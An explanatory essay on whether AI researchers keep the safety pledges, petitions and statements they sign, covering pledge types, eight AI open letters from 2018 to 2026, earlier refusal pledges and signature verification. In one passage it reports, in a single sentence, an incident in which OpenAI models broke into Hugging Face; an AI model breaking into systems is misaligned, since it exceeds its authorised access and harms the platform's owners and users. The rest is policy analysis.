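# Tracking whether AI researchers keep the safety pledges they sign

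## What researchers sign, and what tracking it would mean

AI researchers often sign public statements about the dangers of their field. These statements look much alike but differ greatly in what they commit signers to. Suppose one researcher signs "I will not work on autonomous weapons" and another signs "governments should ban autonomous weapons", and five years later both write targeting software for an arms manufacturer. The first has broken a promise, while the second may look like a hypocrite but never said anything about his own work and may still be hoping for the ban.

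Tracking a pledge means checking, after people sign it, whether they kept it. Charities that collect giving pledges do this, and so do political scientists who study election manifestos. Hardly anyone does this in AI, partly because many of the texts researchers sign contain nothing to track.

### Pledges, petitions and statements of belief

A pledge is a signer's public promise about their own conduct. In 2024, more than 100 senior scientists who use AI to design proteins signed one, promising to "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm", according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. The number of signers later passed 170. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* mentions a second promise in the same document, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen for biosecurity risks. A lab's invoices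 would be strong evidence of whether its head kept the promise about suppliers, but it is hard to think of a document that would show whether a signer kept the promise about overall harm.

Political scientists define "pledge" more strictly. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) counts a commitment as a pledge only if it is detailed enough for researchers to test afterwards whether the party fulfilled it. By that definition, the DNA clause is a pledge, but the clause about harm probably isn't. For AI, the wider definition seems more useful because it includes real promises that are too vague to score.

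A petition is a signed request for somebody else, such as a government or an employer, to act. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs, the companies developing the most capable AI models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its central sentence begins "We request that the U.S. government support an international effort", and the effort is to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. They could all keep building models without violating anything in the petition. Some signers were also unsure about the request itself. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one.

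A statement of belief is a signed opinion that neither promises nor requests an action. The best-known AI example is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which reads in part "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The word "should" brings it close to a request, but it isn't addressed to anyone in particular. The statement's organisers wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. About the only thing that can happen after signing is that a signer changes her mind.

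Some pledges are conditional, taking effect only if a stated event occurs. More than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed one in November 2023, after the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Fortune (2023) quoted them as writing, "We will take this step imminently unless all current board members resign". The dispute was more about who ran the company than about safety, but it is a rare case of lab employees promising, in large numbers, to make a personal sacrifice. OpenAI (2023) soon announced Altman's return and a new initial board, and the staff stayed. One member of the old board, Adam D'Angelo, also stayed, so on a literal reading the condition for leaving still held and several hundred people broke their word. Recording it that way would be unreasonable, since the signers had got most of what they wanted, so a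 tracker would need to consider more than the pledge's text.

More often, the condition is the number of people who sign. On If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page that accompanies a book arguing against building AI far smarter than people, visitors promise to march in Washington if 100,000 people promise the same. When the count was 1,056, the pledge did not yet require anyone to march. The page's designer, Raemon, describes such promises as easy to make in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*. In the discussion underneath, he expects that many people who sign up will mean something closer to "80% likely to attend", which matters for anyone who hopes to hold them to the pledge later.

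A version for lab researchers has only been proposed. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) suggests that each signer agree to stop working on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab sign too. The values of N and K haven't been set yet. Until enough people had signed, the organisers would keep the names secret and publish only the number of signers at each lab, without naming the labs.

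Real documents mix these kinds freely. In the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), the signers call on governments to pass laws and, in the next sentence, promise not to take part in developing or using such weapons themselves. OCTAI, an Oxford group whose largest contingent is theologians, has tried to keep the two apart. Its *Oxford Oath and open letter text* has a letter for people who support a list of statements, followed by a personal oath to take before witnesses. According to OCTAI's *Methodology*, the group opened the letter for signature while it was still revising the oath. The letter still contains a few promises, including one to "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience" when conscience and profession conflict.

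Petitions can also contain pledges. The novelist Robin Sloan joined a protest march in San Francisco that demanded the head of every major lab publicly commit to pausing if every other major lab credibly did the same. The marchers were petitioning for a conditional pledge, and if a chief executive made it, that executive would be the one to track. It is therefore safer to sort each sentence by who is supposed to do what than to sort whole documents.

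### Four tasks under one name

Tracking a pledge can mean any of four tasks: recording who signed, confirming that the signers still stand by the pledge, finding out what they did, or publishing a verdict on what they did. These tasks take different skills and upset different people, and an organiser can stop after any of them.

Many organisers only record signatures. The Future of Life Institute verifies e-mail addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of its data team review the signatures it publishes, but these checks only concern whether the person signed. A signature registry is a maintained record of who signed which text, when, and whether they have withdrawn. The date matters because the list can change quickly. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026), an outsider, saved a copy of that petition's list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatories. *Open letters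 about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gave the number as 1,324 by 2 August. Without dated copies, nobody could later tell who had signed at the start.

Confirming means going back to the signers and asking. In August 2026 the blogger Lovkush described a conversation at a house party with an Anthropic researcher who works on making models more powerful. Lovkush suggested that lab staff publish their personal red lines, the events that would make them quit. The researcher thought people would copy and paste a standard statement with no consequences attached. Lovkush then proposed a smaller step, in which each person posts every six months that they have reflected on the risks and benefits of working at the lab and have decided to stay or leave. Lovkush admits that people could copy and paste this too, but hoped most would not post it without reflecting first. Even if everyone posted honestly,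 readers would learn only who was still comfortable in the job, not what anyone did there.

Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members promise a share of their income to charity, comes closer to finding out whether people keep their pledges. Every year it asks members to record their income and donations. It tells members who would rather not that they can just reply to say whether they have kept the pledge. A member who replies "yes" confirms that she still considers herself committed, but the organisation doesn't learn how much she earned or gave. *How do you keep track of whether I follow through* lists one use of the figures that other members record, which is to work out what proportion follow through. The organisation can do this without publishing anything about individual members.

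A tracker is a project that records over time whether signers do what they promised, so a registry alone is not a tracker. A tracker doesn't have to publish verdicts on named people, which require more than evidence. A patient researcher can find out that a signer took a job at a company with one military contract, but deciding whether the job amounts to "supporting" autonomous weapons requires a rule about what the word covers, and the signer may have had a different one in mind.

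Trackers can also start with a signer's conduct, since they can learn a good deal about it from her papers and patents without asking whether she still stands by the pledge.

### What can become of a signer

In January 2021, a hypothetical researcher named Joan is at a university, training software to count sheep in aerial photographs. She signs this pledge: "I will not work on weapons that select their own targets. I will confirm this every January. If I miss two Januaries in a row, my pledge ends."

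For two years, all her papers and grants are about sheep, and she confirms her pledge each January. She is keeping it, and anyone who looks can see that.

In the summer of 2023 she joins a drone company that sells to farmers and to an army. Her title is "perception engineer" and she stops publishing. In January 2024 she confirms her pledge again, with one word. Outsiders now can't tell whether she is keeping her promise, so her state is unknown. She is still keeping it if she works on crop spraying. But if she is teaching a munition to pick its targets, she has been in breach since the day she started, whether or not anyone ever finds out, and her confirmation would also be a lie.

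Before starting on the munition, she could have withdrawn from the pledge by writing to the registry to say that she no longer stood by it. People may think less of her for withdrawing, but she would not have broken her word. Withdrawal applies only from then on, so a breach in February still counts if she withdraws in March.

Late in 2024 Joan changes jobs again, to a frontier lab. The reminders keep going to her address at the drone company. She doesn't reply in January 2025 or January 2026, so the pledge ends under its own terms. This is a lapse, the end of a pledge through silence or expiry. The lapse is not evidence against Joan, who may never have seen the reminders. If she had signed a pledge without the two-January rule, she would still be bound by it, and a tracker would have to write "unknown" again.

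"Kept", "broken", "withdrawn" and "lapsed" describe what happened to Joan's promise. "Unknown" means that whoever is tracking it doesn't know which of these happened, so it isn't a midpoint between kept and broken. It will probably be the most common entry on a long list of names. Counting unknowns as kept makes the pledge look better observed than the evidence shows, while counting them as broken accuses people who may have done nothing wrong.

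Existing pledges don't always distinguish withdrawing from breaking a pledge. Giving What We Can's *How permanent is a giving pledge?* uses "withdraw" and "break" for the same act, and it allows two good reasons for withdrawing: extreme personal cost and the discovery of a way to do more good. That may do little harm with donations. In an AI pledge, though, the second reason would excuse a great deal, since a researcher who takes a job doing work they once swore off can often argue sincerely that a careful person in the job does more good than a careless one. Members who leave can rejoin later. Giving What We Can's *How can I resign or unpledge for my pledge?* explains that their names disappear from the members list in the meantime. This is kind to them, but readers of the list can't tell who withdrew and who never signed.

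Changing jobs can also be enough to end a promise. Joan made hers as an individual, so it still applied after she changed jobs. But the researchers in the proposed walkout would sign as employees of a particular lab, and would be expected to revoke the pledge when they left.

### Whether anyone should do it

Signing a pledge takes little effort, and people who mean to keep it get the same credit for signing as people who don't. If signers expect somebody to check, those who don't mean it have a reason not to sign, and the public can start to learn something from who did. The AI Elections Accord, a 2024 agreement among technology companies about deceptive AI content in elections, didn't require progress reports. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, many companies could therefore take the goodwill that came with signing and never account for what they did next. An individual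 researcher has less to gain from publicity, but faces a similar temptation.

Checking can also clear people of undeserved distrust. In 31 of 33 countries in a survey that Thomson and colleagues cite, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their promises. But the researchers checked 18,743 election pledges in 12 countries and found that most parties that got into government had kept a large share of theirs. AI researchers who sign pledges may be distrusted just as unfairly, or the distrust may be deserved, but there is no way to know without records.

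Tracking would also help the organisers of pledges. Giving What We Can wants to know what proportion of its members follow through, partly because this shows whether the commitment is realistic. If protein designers were keeping the DNA clause, but none of them could name anything the clause about harm had stopped them from doing, the next people to draft a pledge would know to write clauses like the DNA one. People asked to sign later could also judge how much their signature would achieve. This matters most when signing is risky. A researcher on an H-1B work visa who loses her job over a walkout has 60 days to find a new sponsor, so before joining she would surely like to know whether colleagues who made similar promises kept them.

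One objection to tracking is that a promise of conscience is not a contract, and that an outsider who audits one has misunderstood it. This is a reason not to publish verdicts on named people, but a much weaker reason not to ask them how it went. EA Funds' *Pledge Information* says the 10% giving pledge is "in no way legally binding" and "enforced solely by your own conscience". Joan, likewise, was not paid for her promise, and nobody can sue her over it. Wording precise enough for a stranger to score also starts to read like a contract, which may put off people who would have kept a plainer promise. But people who sign in public usually do so partly to influence others, who then have a fair interest in whether the promise was true. Giving What We Can respects both concerns by asking its members every year and letting them decline to answer.

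The worry about names is harder to answer, because it applies as soon as there is a list. An employer could use a register of people who have sworn off certain work to avoid hiring them, and a government could use it to find out who might refuse. The walkout proposal would keep names secret for this sort of reason, although by its own account there is probably no risk-free way even to verify a work e-mail address. The petition *Pacing the Frontier* committed its signers to nothing, yet 267 of the 1,134 on akrolsmir's copy had kept their names off the public list.

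## Why AI open letters have almost never been tracked

Of eight prominent letters that AI researchers signed between 2018 and 2026, only two contain substantial promises about the signers' own conduct: the autonomous weapons pledge and the protein designers' commitments. In the other six, the signers state an opinion or ask somebody else to act, which leaves a tracker with almost nothing to check. This explains most of the lack of tracking, but not all of it, because the protein designers made at least one promise that a tracker could confirm from their invoices.

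### Eight letters side by side

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, signed in June 2024 by thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asked AI companies not to punish staff who criticise their company over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

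In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to "stand together" against the Pentagon (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). The Pentagon wanted permission to use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight.

In the table, an act counts as observable if outsiders could in principle see whether it happened, no matter who is supposed to do it. The date column covers deadlines and reviews.

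| Letter | Signers | Binds the signer? | Observable act? | Date? | Organiser responsible for follow-up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons pledge (2018) | 5,218 | Yes | Partly: developing or trading the weapons is clear, "supporting" them is not | None | None named |
| Pause letter (2023) | 31,810 | No, it addresses labs and then governments | Yes, by labs: halting their largest training runs | At least six months, starting immediately | None named |
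| Statement on AI Risk (2023) | More than 350 at launch | No | None | None | None named |
| Right to Warn (2024) | 13 | Barely: signers accept using an internal channel first, once an adequate one exists | Yes, by companies: dropping agreements that forbid criticism | None | None named |
| Protein-design commitments (2024) | More than 170 | Yes | Partly: buying DNA only from suppliers that screen | "Regular" reviews, no fixed date | Signers jointly, for reviewing the text |
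| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | 134,015 | No | Yes: a ban | None | None named |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" (2026) | Nearly 900 | No, it addresses employers | Partly: refusing the Pentagon's terms | None | None named |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) | More than 1,300 | No, it addresses the US government | Loosely: supporting an international effort | None | None named |

Published signer counts for the letters conflict. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives over 50,000 signatures for the pause letter in its first two months. The Future of Life Institute's page later showed 31,810, perhaps because staff had removed fake or unconfirmed names. For the superintelligence statement, the institute's list of letters gives 134,015 signatures. A copy of the statement's site, probably an older one, shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The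 institute also dates the statement to 22 September 2025, a month before Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), presumably because it collected the first names in private.

Some of the difference comes from new signatures. "We Will Not Be Divided" had a little over 200 names when Axios published *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, and nearly 900 when Fortune (2026) wrote about it in March.

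### Letters that ask somebody else to act

*Pacing the Frontier* won support quickly. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on the first day that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. A week later, Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed it in a statement (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had signed the petition, went much further and wrote that companies "must slow the pace" of improving their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported him (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*).

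The petition may have had little to do with Amodei's essay. He said two other things had convinced him, AI's growing role in improving AI and an incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. But people could check one part of his plan, which was for companies to take in outside evaluators. Altman said OpenAI would do this too, and by mid-November both Anthropic and OpenAI had announced such arrangements.

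There is nothing comparable to check for the petition's ordinary signers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they don't want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

The signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" left just as little to check, because they hadn't said they would resign if their employers ignored them. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, but the signers who stayed at their companies broke no promise. Fortune reported that employees of Google and OpenAI then filed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, signing in a personal capacity. The superintelligence statement hasn't been followed by a ban, though one group of researchers has described what an international agreement for one could contain. Most of the statement's signers are members of the public, who weren't going to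 build superintelligence anyway.

A few people who sign petitions can do what the petition asks, and their cases are harder to judge. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced xAI that July. He broke no promise, because he hadn't made one. If he had signed a personal pledge with the letter's terms, he would probably have kept it, since xAI's first model, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4 by the company's own figures.

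The thirteen signers of *A Right to Warn* conceded that once a company had an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns, staff should use it before going to the public. This is close to a conditional pledge, but it is hard to track because the signers didn't say who would decide whether a process was adequate, and six of them were anonymous.

Another common explanation for the lack of tracking is vague wording, which was probably deliberate in *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan calls the language "notably careful and slightly vague". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, defends the vagueness as necessary to get so many important people to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi quotes, was more critical. He suspected that readers would take "address emerging risks" to mean today's security failures, while signers meant machines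 that could replace humanity.

But wording can't be the main reason. The pause letter named an act, a threshold and a duration, which is much more to go on than most letters offer, even if outsiders would have struggled to tell whether a model in training was "more powerful than GPT-4". Still, nobody could track its signers, because it was the labs that were supposed to pause.

### What people did follow up

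The pause letter is the main exception. Several people went back to it within a year, and each measured something different.

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, were the first to follow up with signers of the letter calling for a six-month pause. They wrote to early signers within weeks, sending 143 e-mails, getting 37 contributions and interviewing 21 people. Almost none of the signers they heard from had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter. The students admit that their sample is small and biased. They also studied why people had signed, and didn't set out to learn whether anyone had changed what they worked on.

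The next wave of commentary came at the six-month mark, 22 September 2023. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the pause had not happened. Gizmodo listed the advances in AI since the letter and compared the supposed pause to a starting gun. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), in which eight prominent signers commented on what had happened. They wrote about politicians, companies and public opinion, but hardly mentioned their own work. Gary Marcus, one of the eight, complained that there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws.

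After a year the institute's executive director reported again, writing in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and that "If anything they have sped up" (Aguirre, 2024). He gave governments more credit, citing President Biden's executive order on AI, the first international AI safety summit and the European Union's AI Act. He did not cover what the signers themselves did, which is reasonable, since they had only asked for a pause. But journalists and organisers followed up on schedule partly because the letter gave them a date, and the weapons pledge has no date that would prompt anyone to check on it.

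The organisers' aims better explain the lack of tracking. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". His main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. By that measure, the letter had succeeded within weeks, and checking on the signers would have added nothing.

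Other organisers wanted to create common knowledge, where people know something and also know that everyone else knows it. A researcher who privately fears that AI could be catastrophic may keep quiet for years if she thinks she is alone. When hundreds of her colleagues sign a public statement, she learns that they share her fear, and they learn the same about each other. Both the Center for AI Safety and the organisers of the superintelligence statement gave this as their purpose, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave it as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" argued that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The list of names and the news coverage create common knowledge regardless of what signers do in the following years.

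This fits the petitions and statements of belief well, but not the weapons pledge, which its organisers presented as a change in conduct. The launch announcement, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), describes AI leaders as having "taken concrete action", and in it Tegmark is excited to see them "implementing a policy" that politicians had failed to put into effect. By then 2,400 individuals and more than 160 organisations had signed. If a policy is in effect, someone should be able to check whether people follow it, but the pledge's text doesn't provide for that.

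### The protein designers' commitments

The protein designers came closest to writing a trackable pledge. Their text came out of an AI safety summit that the Institute for Protein Design held in October 2023. The signers lead research teams and include the institute's director, David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The institute still invites other senior researchers to join.

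Most of the ten commitments would be hard to score. *Toward Managing AI Bio Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists several. The signers promised to evaluate the risks of their models, to disclose the risks of their research as well as the benefits, to report concerning research practices, and to revise the commitments "as needed". The article describes the commitments as "relatively short on concrete actions", and a tracker would largely have to agree. If a signer has reported nobody in two years, for example, it would be hard to tell whether she saw nothing worrying or ignored what she saw.

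The promise about DNA is different. A dangerous protein designed on a computer is only a string of letters until somebody makes it. To do that, a lab typically orders DNA that encodes the protein and puts it into cells, which build the protein. A supplier that screens its orders compares the requested sequence with known dangerous ones and may also look into the customer. This is why the signers, in a passage The Decoder quotes, call the manufacture of synthetic DNA "a key biosecurity checkpoint".

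A tracker would need a lab's invoices and a list of the suppliers that screen. The list could start with the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen orders. But a supplier outside the group may screen just as carefully, and some labs have their own machines for making short pieces of DNA.

Perfect compliance might also overstate the pledge's effect. Many large suppliers were already screening in 2024, so a signer could keep the promise without changing suppliers. Finding out how many labs switched because of the pledge would require asking them.

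Nobody seems to have asked where the signers' labs bought their DNA. In January 2025, the organisations behind an event on AI and protein design restated their commitment to the text in Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025). They included CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. A workshop followed the next day, and *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* lists the resulting actions for scientists, policy staff and funders. The signers had promised to keep reviewing their principles, and the workshop arguably helps them do so. But neither the restatement nor the workshop required finding out where any lab had bought its DNA.

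The closest thing to a tracker, *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025), covers tools instead of signers. It collects between 10 and 20 examples of what the developers of biological AI tools say and do about misuse. For AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, it records a statement acknowledging the risk, advice from experts, an evaluation of the risk, and consultations.

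The protein designers also promised to evaluate risks, so somebody could match tools in the repository to the signers who built them and see who had published an evaluation. But the repository's makers built it to give developers examples to follow when writing their own statements, and they relied on what developers had made public about themselves. A missing entry could therefore mean that a lab had done no evaluation, or that it had done one and not published it.

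### Secrecy, money and embarrassment

Secrecy explains little about why these eight letters have gone untracked, because in the letters from lab employees the signers promised next to nothing about their own work. It would be a serious obstacle to tracking such promises. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* complains that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", and people who can't talk about dangers at work are unlikely to be free to publish a list of their projects. Secrecy matters more for the weapons pledge, since a good deal of military research is secret. It doesn't explain why nobody has checked the protein designers' purchases, which are hardly trade secrets.

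Lack of money is a better explanation, though it explains the lack of repeated follow-ups better than the lack of a first one. Struckman and Kupiec ran their survey in about three weeks, for a university course, and an organiser who already has signers' e-mail addresses can send them one question for almost nothing. Later follow-ups are more expensive because people change jobs. The Center for AI Safety's page, which correctly records signers' titles as of 2023, lists Dawn Song and Anca Dragan as professors at Berkeley. Three years later, *Pacing the Frontier* lists Song as a vice president at Meta and Dragan at Google. Anyone following up several hundred signers would have to find many of them again, then do the same a few years later, and few funders are keen to pay for that.

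Still, a lack of money doesn't fully explain why the letters are so rarely tracked. The Future of Life Institute, which organised three of the eight, funds an AI Safety Index that grades companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic came first in the latest edition with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers also found that four companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments about pausing. The institute can therefore compare promises with conduct, and has chosen to do so for companies. That is a sensible priority if it can fund only one tracker, because a company's decision to drop a safeguard matters more than most individual researchers' choices.

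The remaining reason is embarrassment. An organiser who announces 5,000 signatures and later reports that hundreds of signers broke their word damages the pledge and annoys his allies. He will probably also need some of the same people for later letters. Dragan signed the weapons pledge, the extinction-risk statement and *Pacing the Frontier*, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed both *A Right to Warn* and *Pacing the Frontier*. If organisers became known for auditing their signers, fewer people might sign the next letter.

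Fear of embarrassment is a plausible explanation, but there is no direct evidence for it. Organisers are unlikely to give it as a reason, and one who never thought of checking would behave the same way. The Future of Life Institute has been open about another kind of failure, since Aguirre wrote that the companies had ignored the pause letter, but it is easier to admit being ignored by opponents than by friends. The explanation also assumes that the result would be bad, and a good result would help the next organiser a lot. For the two real pledges, it seems more likely that nobody checked because no date was set for it and it was nobody's job.

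### Two refusals from before the AI letters

Technologists had made similar promises before, and comparing two of them with the AI letters helps to tell the explanations apart. In December 2016, a month after Donald Trump was elected US president, technology workers published the Never Again pledge. They promised not to help build databases that the US government could use to target people by race, religion or national origin, and to resign if their employers forced them to take part in such misuse of data. More than 2,800 people had signed when the organisers closed the list.

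None of the eight AI letters requires as great a sacrifice from its signers as the promise to resign, and a resignation is easy enough to observe. But the promise was conditional, and outsiders could rarely see whether the condition had been met. An engineer still in her job in 2019 might never have been asked to build anything objectionable, might have talked her employer out of it, which the pledge also encouraged, or might have built it. The register of Muslims that many signers feared didn't appear during Trump's first term, so for most of them the promise was probably never tested. A tracker would have needed to record these signers separately, because counting them as having kept a promise that never required anything of them would be misleading.

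The pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme for a shield against nuclear missiles, which critics called Star Wars, was far easier to check. In 1985, physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell began asking colleagues to promise not to seek or accept its money. Thousands of scientists and engineers signed, including more than half of the professors in the country's leading physics departments. The organisers could calculate that share because they compared the signatures with the size of each department, which few organisers of AI letters have tried. An outsider did this for *Pacing the Frontier*, using staff numbers from LinkedIn. By his count, which thezvi reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed on the first day, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI.

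The Star Wars pledge is therefore a good test of the explanations. It was a real promise, its wording was clear, and secrecy wasn't much of a problem, because both the Pentagon and the universities knew who had received grants. Officials responded that they had far more applicants than they could fund, which may well have been true but only showed that other people wanted the money. Many signers also gave up little by refusing, since a physicist who studied distant galaxies might never have applied. A useful check would have been to compare the lists of grants with the names of signers whose fields the programme was funding. A graduate student could probably have done this in a few weeks, but if anyone did, the result never became well known.

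## Collecting and verifying signatures

An organiser who wants to check in five years whether people kept a pledge has to record, when they sign, exactly what each person signed and how to find them again. By the time of the check, many signers will have changed jobs, and some will remember promising less than they did. An employer trying to identify signers would want the same records, which is a good reason to keep as few of them as possible.

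### Fixing the text

Organisers have to settle the pledge's wording before collecting signatures, because later edits make it unclear what early signers promised. Suppose Joan promises not to work on "weapons that select their own targets", and a year later the organisers change those words to "military AI". If she then draws maps for the army at her drone company, anyone reading the new text would think she had broken her word.

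The Leiden Declaration, a 2026 petition about the use of AI in mathematics research, has unusually careful records. Under its *Terms of participation*, the organisers will announce any materially different declaration they publish, and existing signatures will not move to it automatically. The registry stores each signature with the time of consent and the version of the site's terms that applied.

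Organisers who expect to revise a pledge, as the protein designers do, could number the versions and ask everyone to sign each new one. Some people won't reply, so the registry will then hold two groups of signers bound by different versions, which is untidy but accurate.

The conditions for signing can change too. DORA is a declaration against judging research by the journal that publishes it. According to DORA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, organisations have had to submit a public statement when they sign since January 2025. Before then, DORA only asked them to post one. A tracker would therefore need to record when each organisation signed to know which conditions applied.

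### Confirming identity

In March 2023, people added false signatures to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* names Sam Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, as people whose signatures were faked. Altman's was perhaps the most misleading, since it made him appear to be asking his own company to stop training its next model.

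The institute struggled to remove fake signatures. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, reported that the names of Altman and Bill Gates were at the top of the list before the letter was officially released. Anthony Aguirre of the institute told him that staff had removed both names and tightened their vetting. Altman's name then reappeared, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. The institute kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones until its vetting caught up.

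According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), people maliciously added names after somebody shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to publish it widely. Even after improving its process, the institute vouched only for the names at the top of the list. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, wrote that Time could not verify all the signatures. Several people in AI told Gorrell that they didn't trust the list.

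Some of the real signers also had second thoughts. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, did sign, but Vice quotes him as saying soon afterwards that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea. Once a list is known to contain fake signatures, it is hard to tell signers with doubts from people who never signed. This would matter more for a pledge, because a signer caught breaking it could say that a prankster had signed for him, and the organiser would need proof that he had signed it himself.

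The Future of Life Institute checks every signature and now also labels some "verified", which means that its staff have been in direct contact with the signer or that the signer has publicly confirmed signing. Public confirmations are particularly useful to people tracking pledges, who can read them without access to the institute's files, but most signers of a letter with 30,000 names will never post one.

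Organisers usually verify everyone else by e-mailing them a link. The Center for AI Safety built such a system before it launched its extinction-risk statement in 2023, and signers had to confirm their work addresses for their signatures to count. Some missed the e-mail and presumably thought they had signed, when the organisers had only an unconfirmed form. The organisers made the e-mail more noticeable and added a note to the form telling signers to expect it.

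The Leiden Declaration's *Verify by Email* page warns that its verification link expires after 20 minutes and that institutional mail filters sometimes hold automated messages. Some corporate mail servers also open every link in a message to scan it for viruses, which could confirm a signature before the signer has read anything. To prevent this, the link leads to a page where the signer must press a button.

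Even a confirmed email address may not belong to the person named, since anybody can open a free account in a professor's name. The Center for AI Safety's team had to investigate doubtful cases one by one and decide which signers were notable enough to list. New names appeared so slowly that one supporter complained publicly. He worried that if he persuaded somebody well known to sign, they would look for their name and not find it.

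The website OpenLetter.net publishes names immediately and asks signers to check one another afterwards. It hosts *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*, a 2024 letter with 1,655 signatures. More people share the checking as a list grows, but a fake signature stays visible until somebody notices it, a problem that hurt the pause letter. The site also shows signers' details to strangers, so it would be a poor fit for a pledge by nervous lab employees.

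For researchers who publish, the best option is probably ORCID, which gives each researcher a permanent identifying number. The Leiden Declaration's *Sign the Declaration* page recommends it to anyone who has one. The signer logs in to ORCID, and the declaration's registry receives her name and number but doesn't store an e-mail address. Her number stays the same when she changes jobs, so a tracker could still find her papers ten years later. But many lab engineers have no reason to keep an ORCID profile, and people fill in much of their profiles themselves. The moderators of the mathematicians' declaration therefore award a separate identity badge only on outside evidence, such as a university web page that names the signer.

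### Confirming employment

Letters from lab employees carry weight largely because of where the signers work. The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided", who did not work for Google or OpenAI, asked each signer to use a work e-mail address or send other proof of employment. One person reviewed the anonymous signatures, and the organisers deleted those signers' identifying details within 24 hours. Engadget reported that about half the signatures were anonymous when the letter had just over 450, so the public was relying on one reviewer for more than 200 of them.

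To their credit, the organisers disclosed two kinds of error. An outsider found a bug in the form and signed with a slogan about letting China win, which the organisers removed within minutes. Two people also signed twice, which the automatic check did not detect. A false entry reading "Anonymous, Google" would be harder to spot than a slogan because it would look like all the others, and after 24 hours nobody could check it again.

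A work e-mail address is good evidence of employment, but the confirmation message passes through the employer's servers. A photograph of a staff badge avoids those servers, but it is easier to forge, and a reviewer outside the company may not know what a real badge looks like. Neither shows what the person does, since recruiters and contractors can have company addresses too. The e-mail badge in the mathematicians' registry names only the domain that the signer confirmed, and the Leiden Declaration terms state that the badge doesn't validate the affiliation the signer typed.

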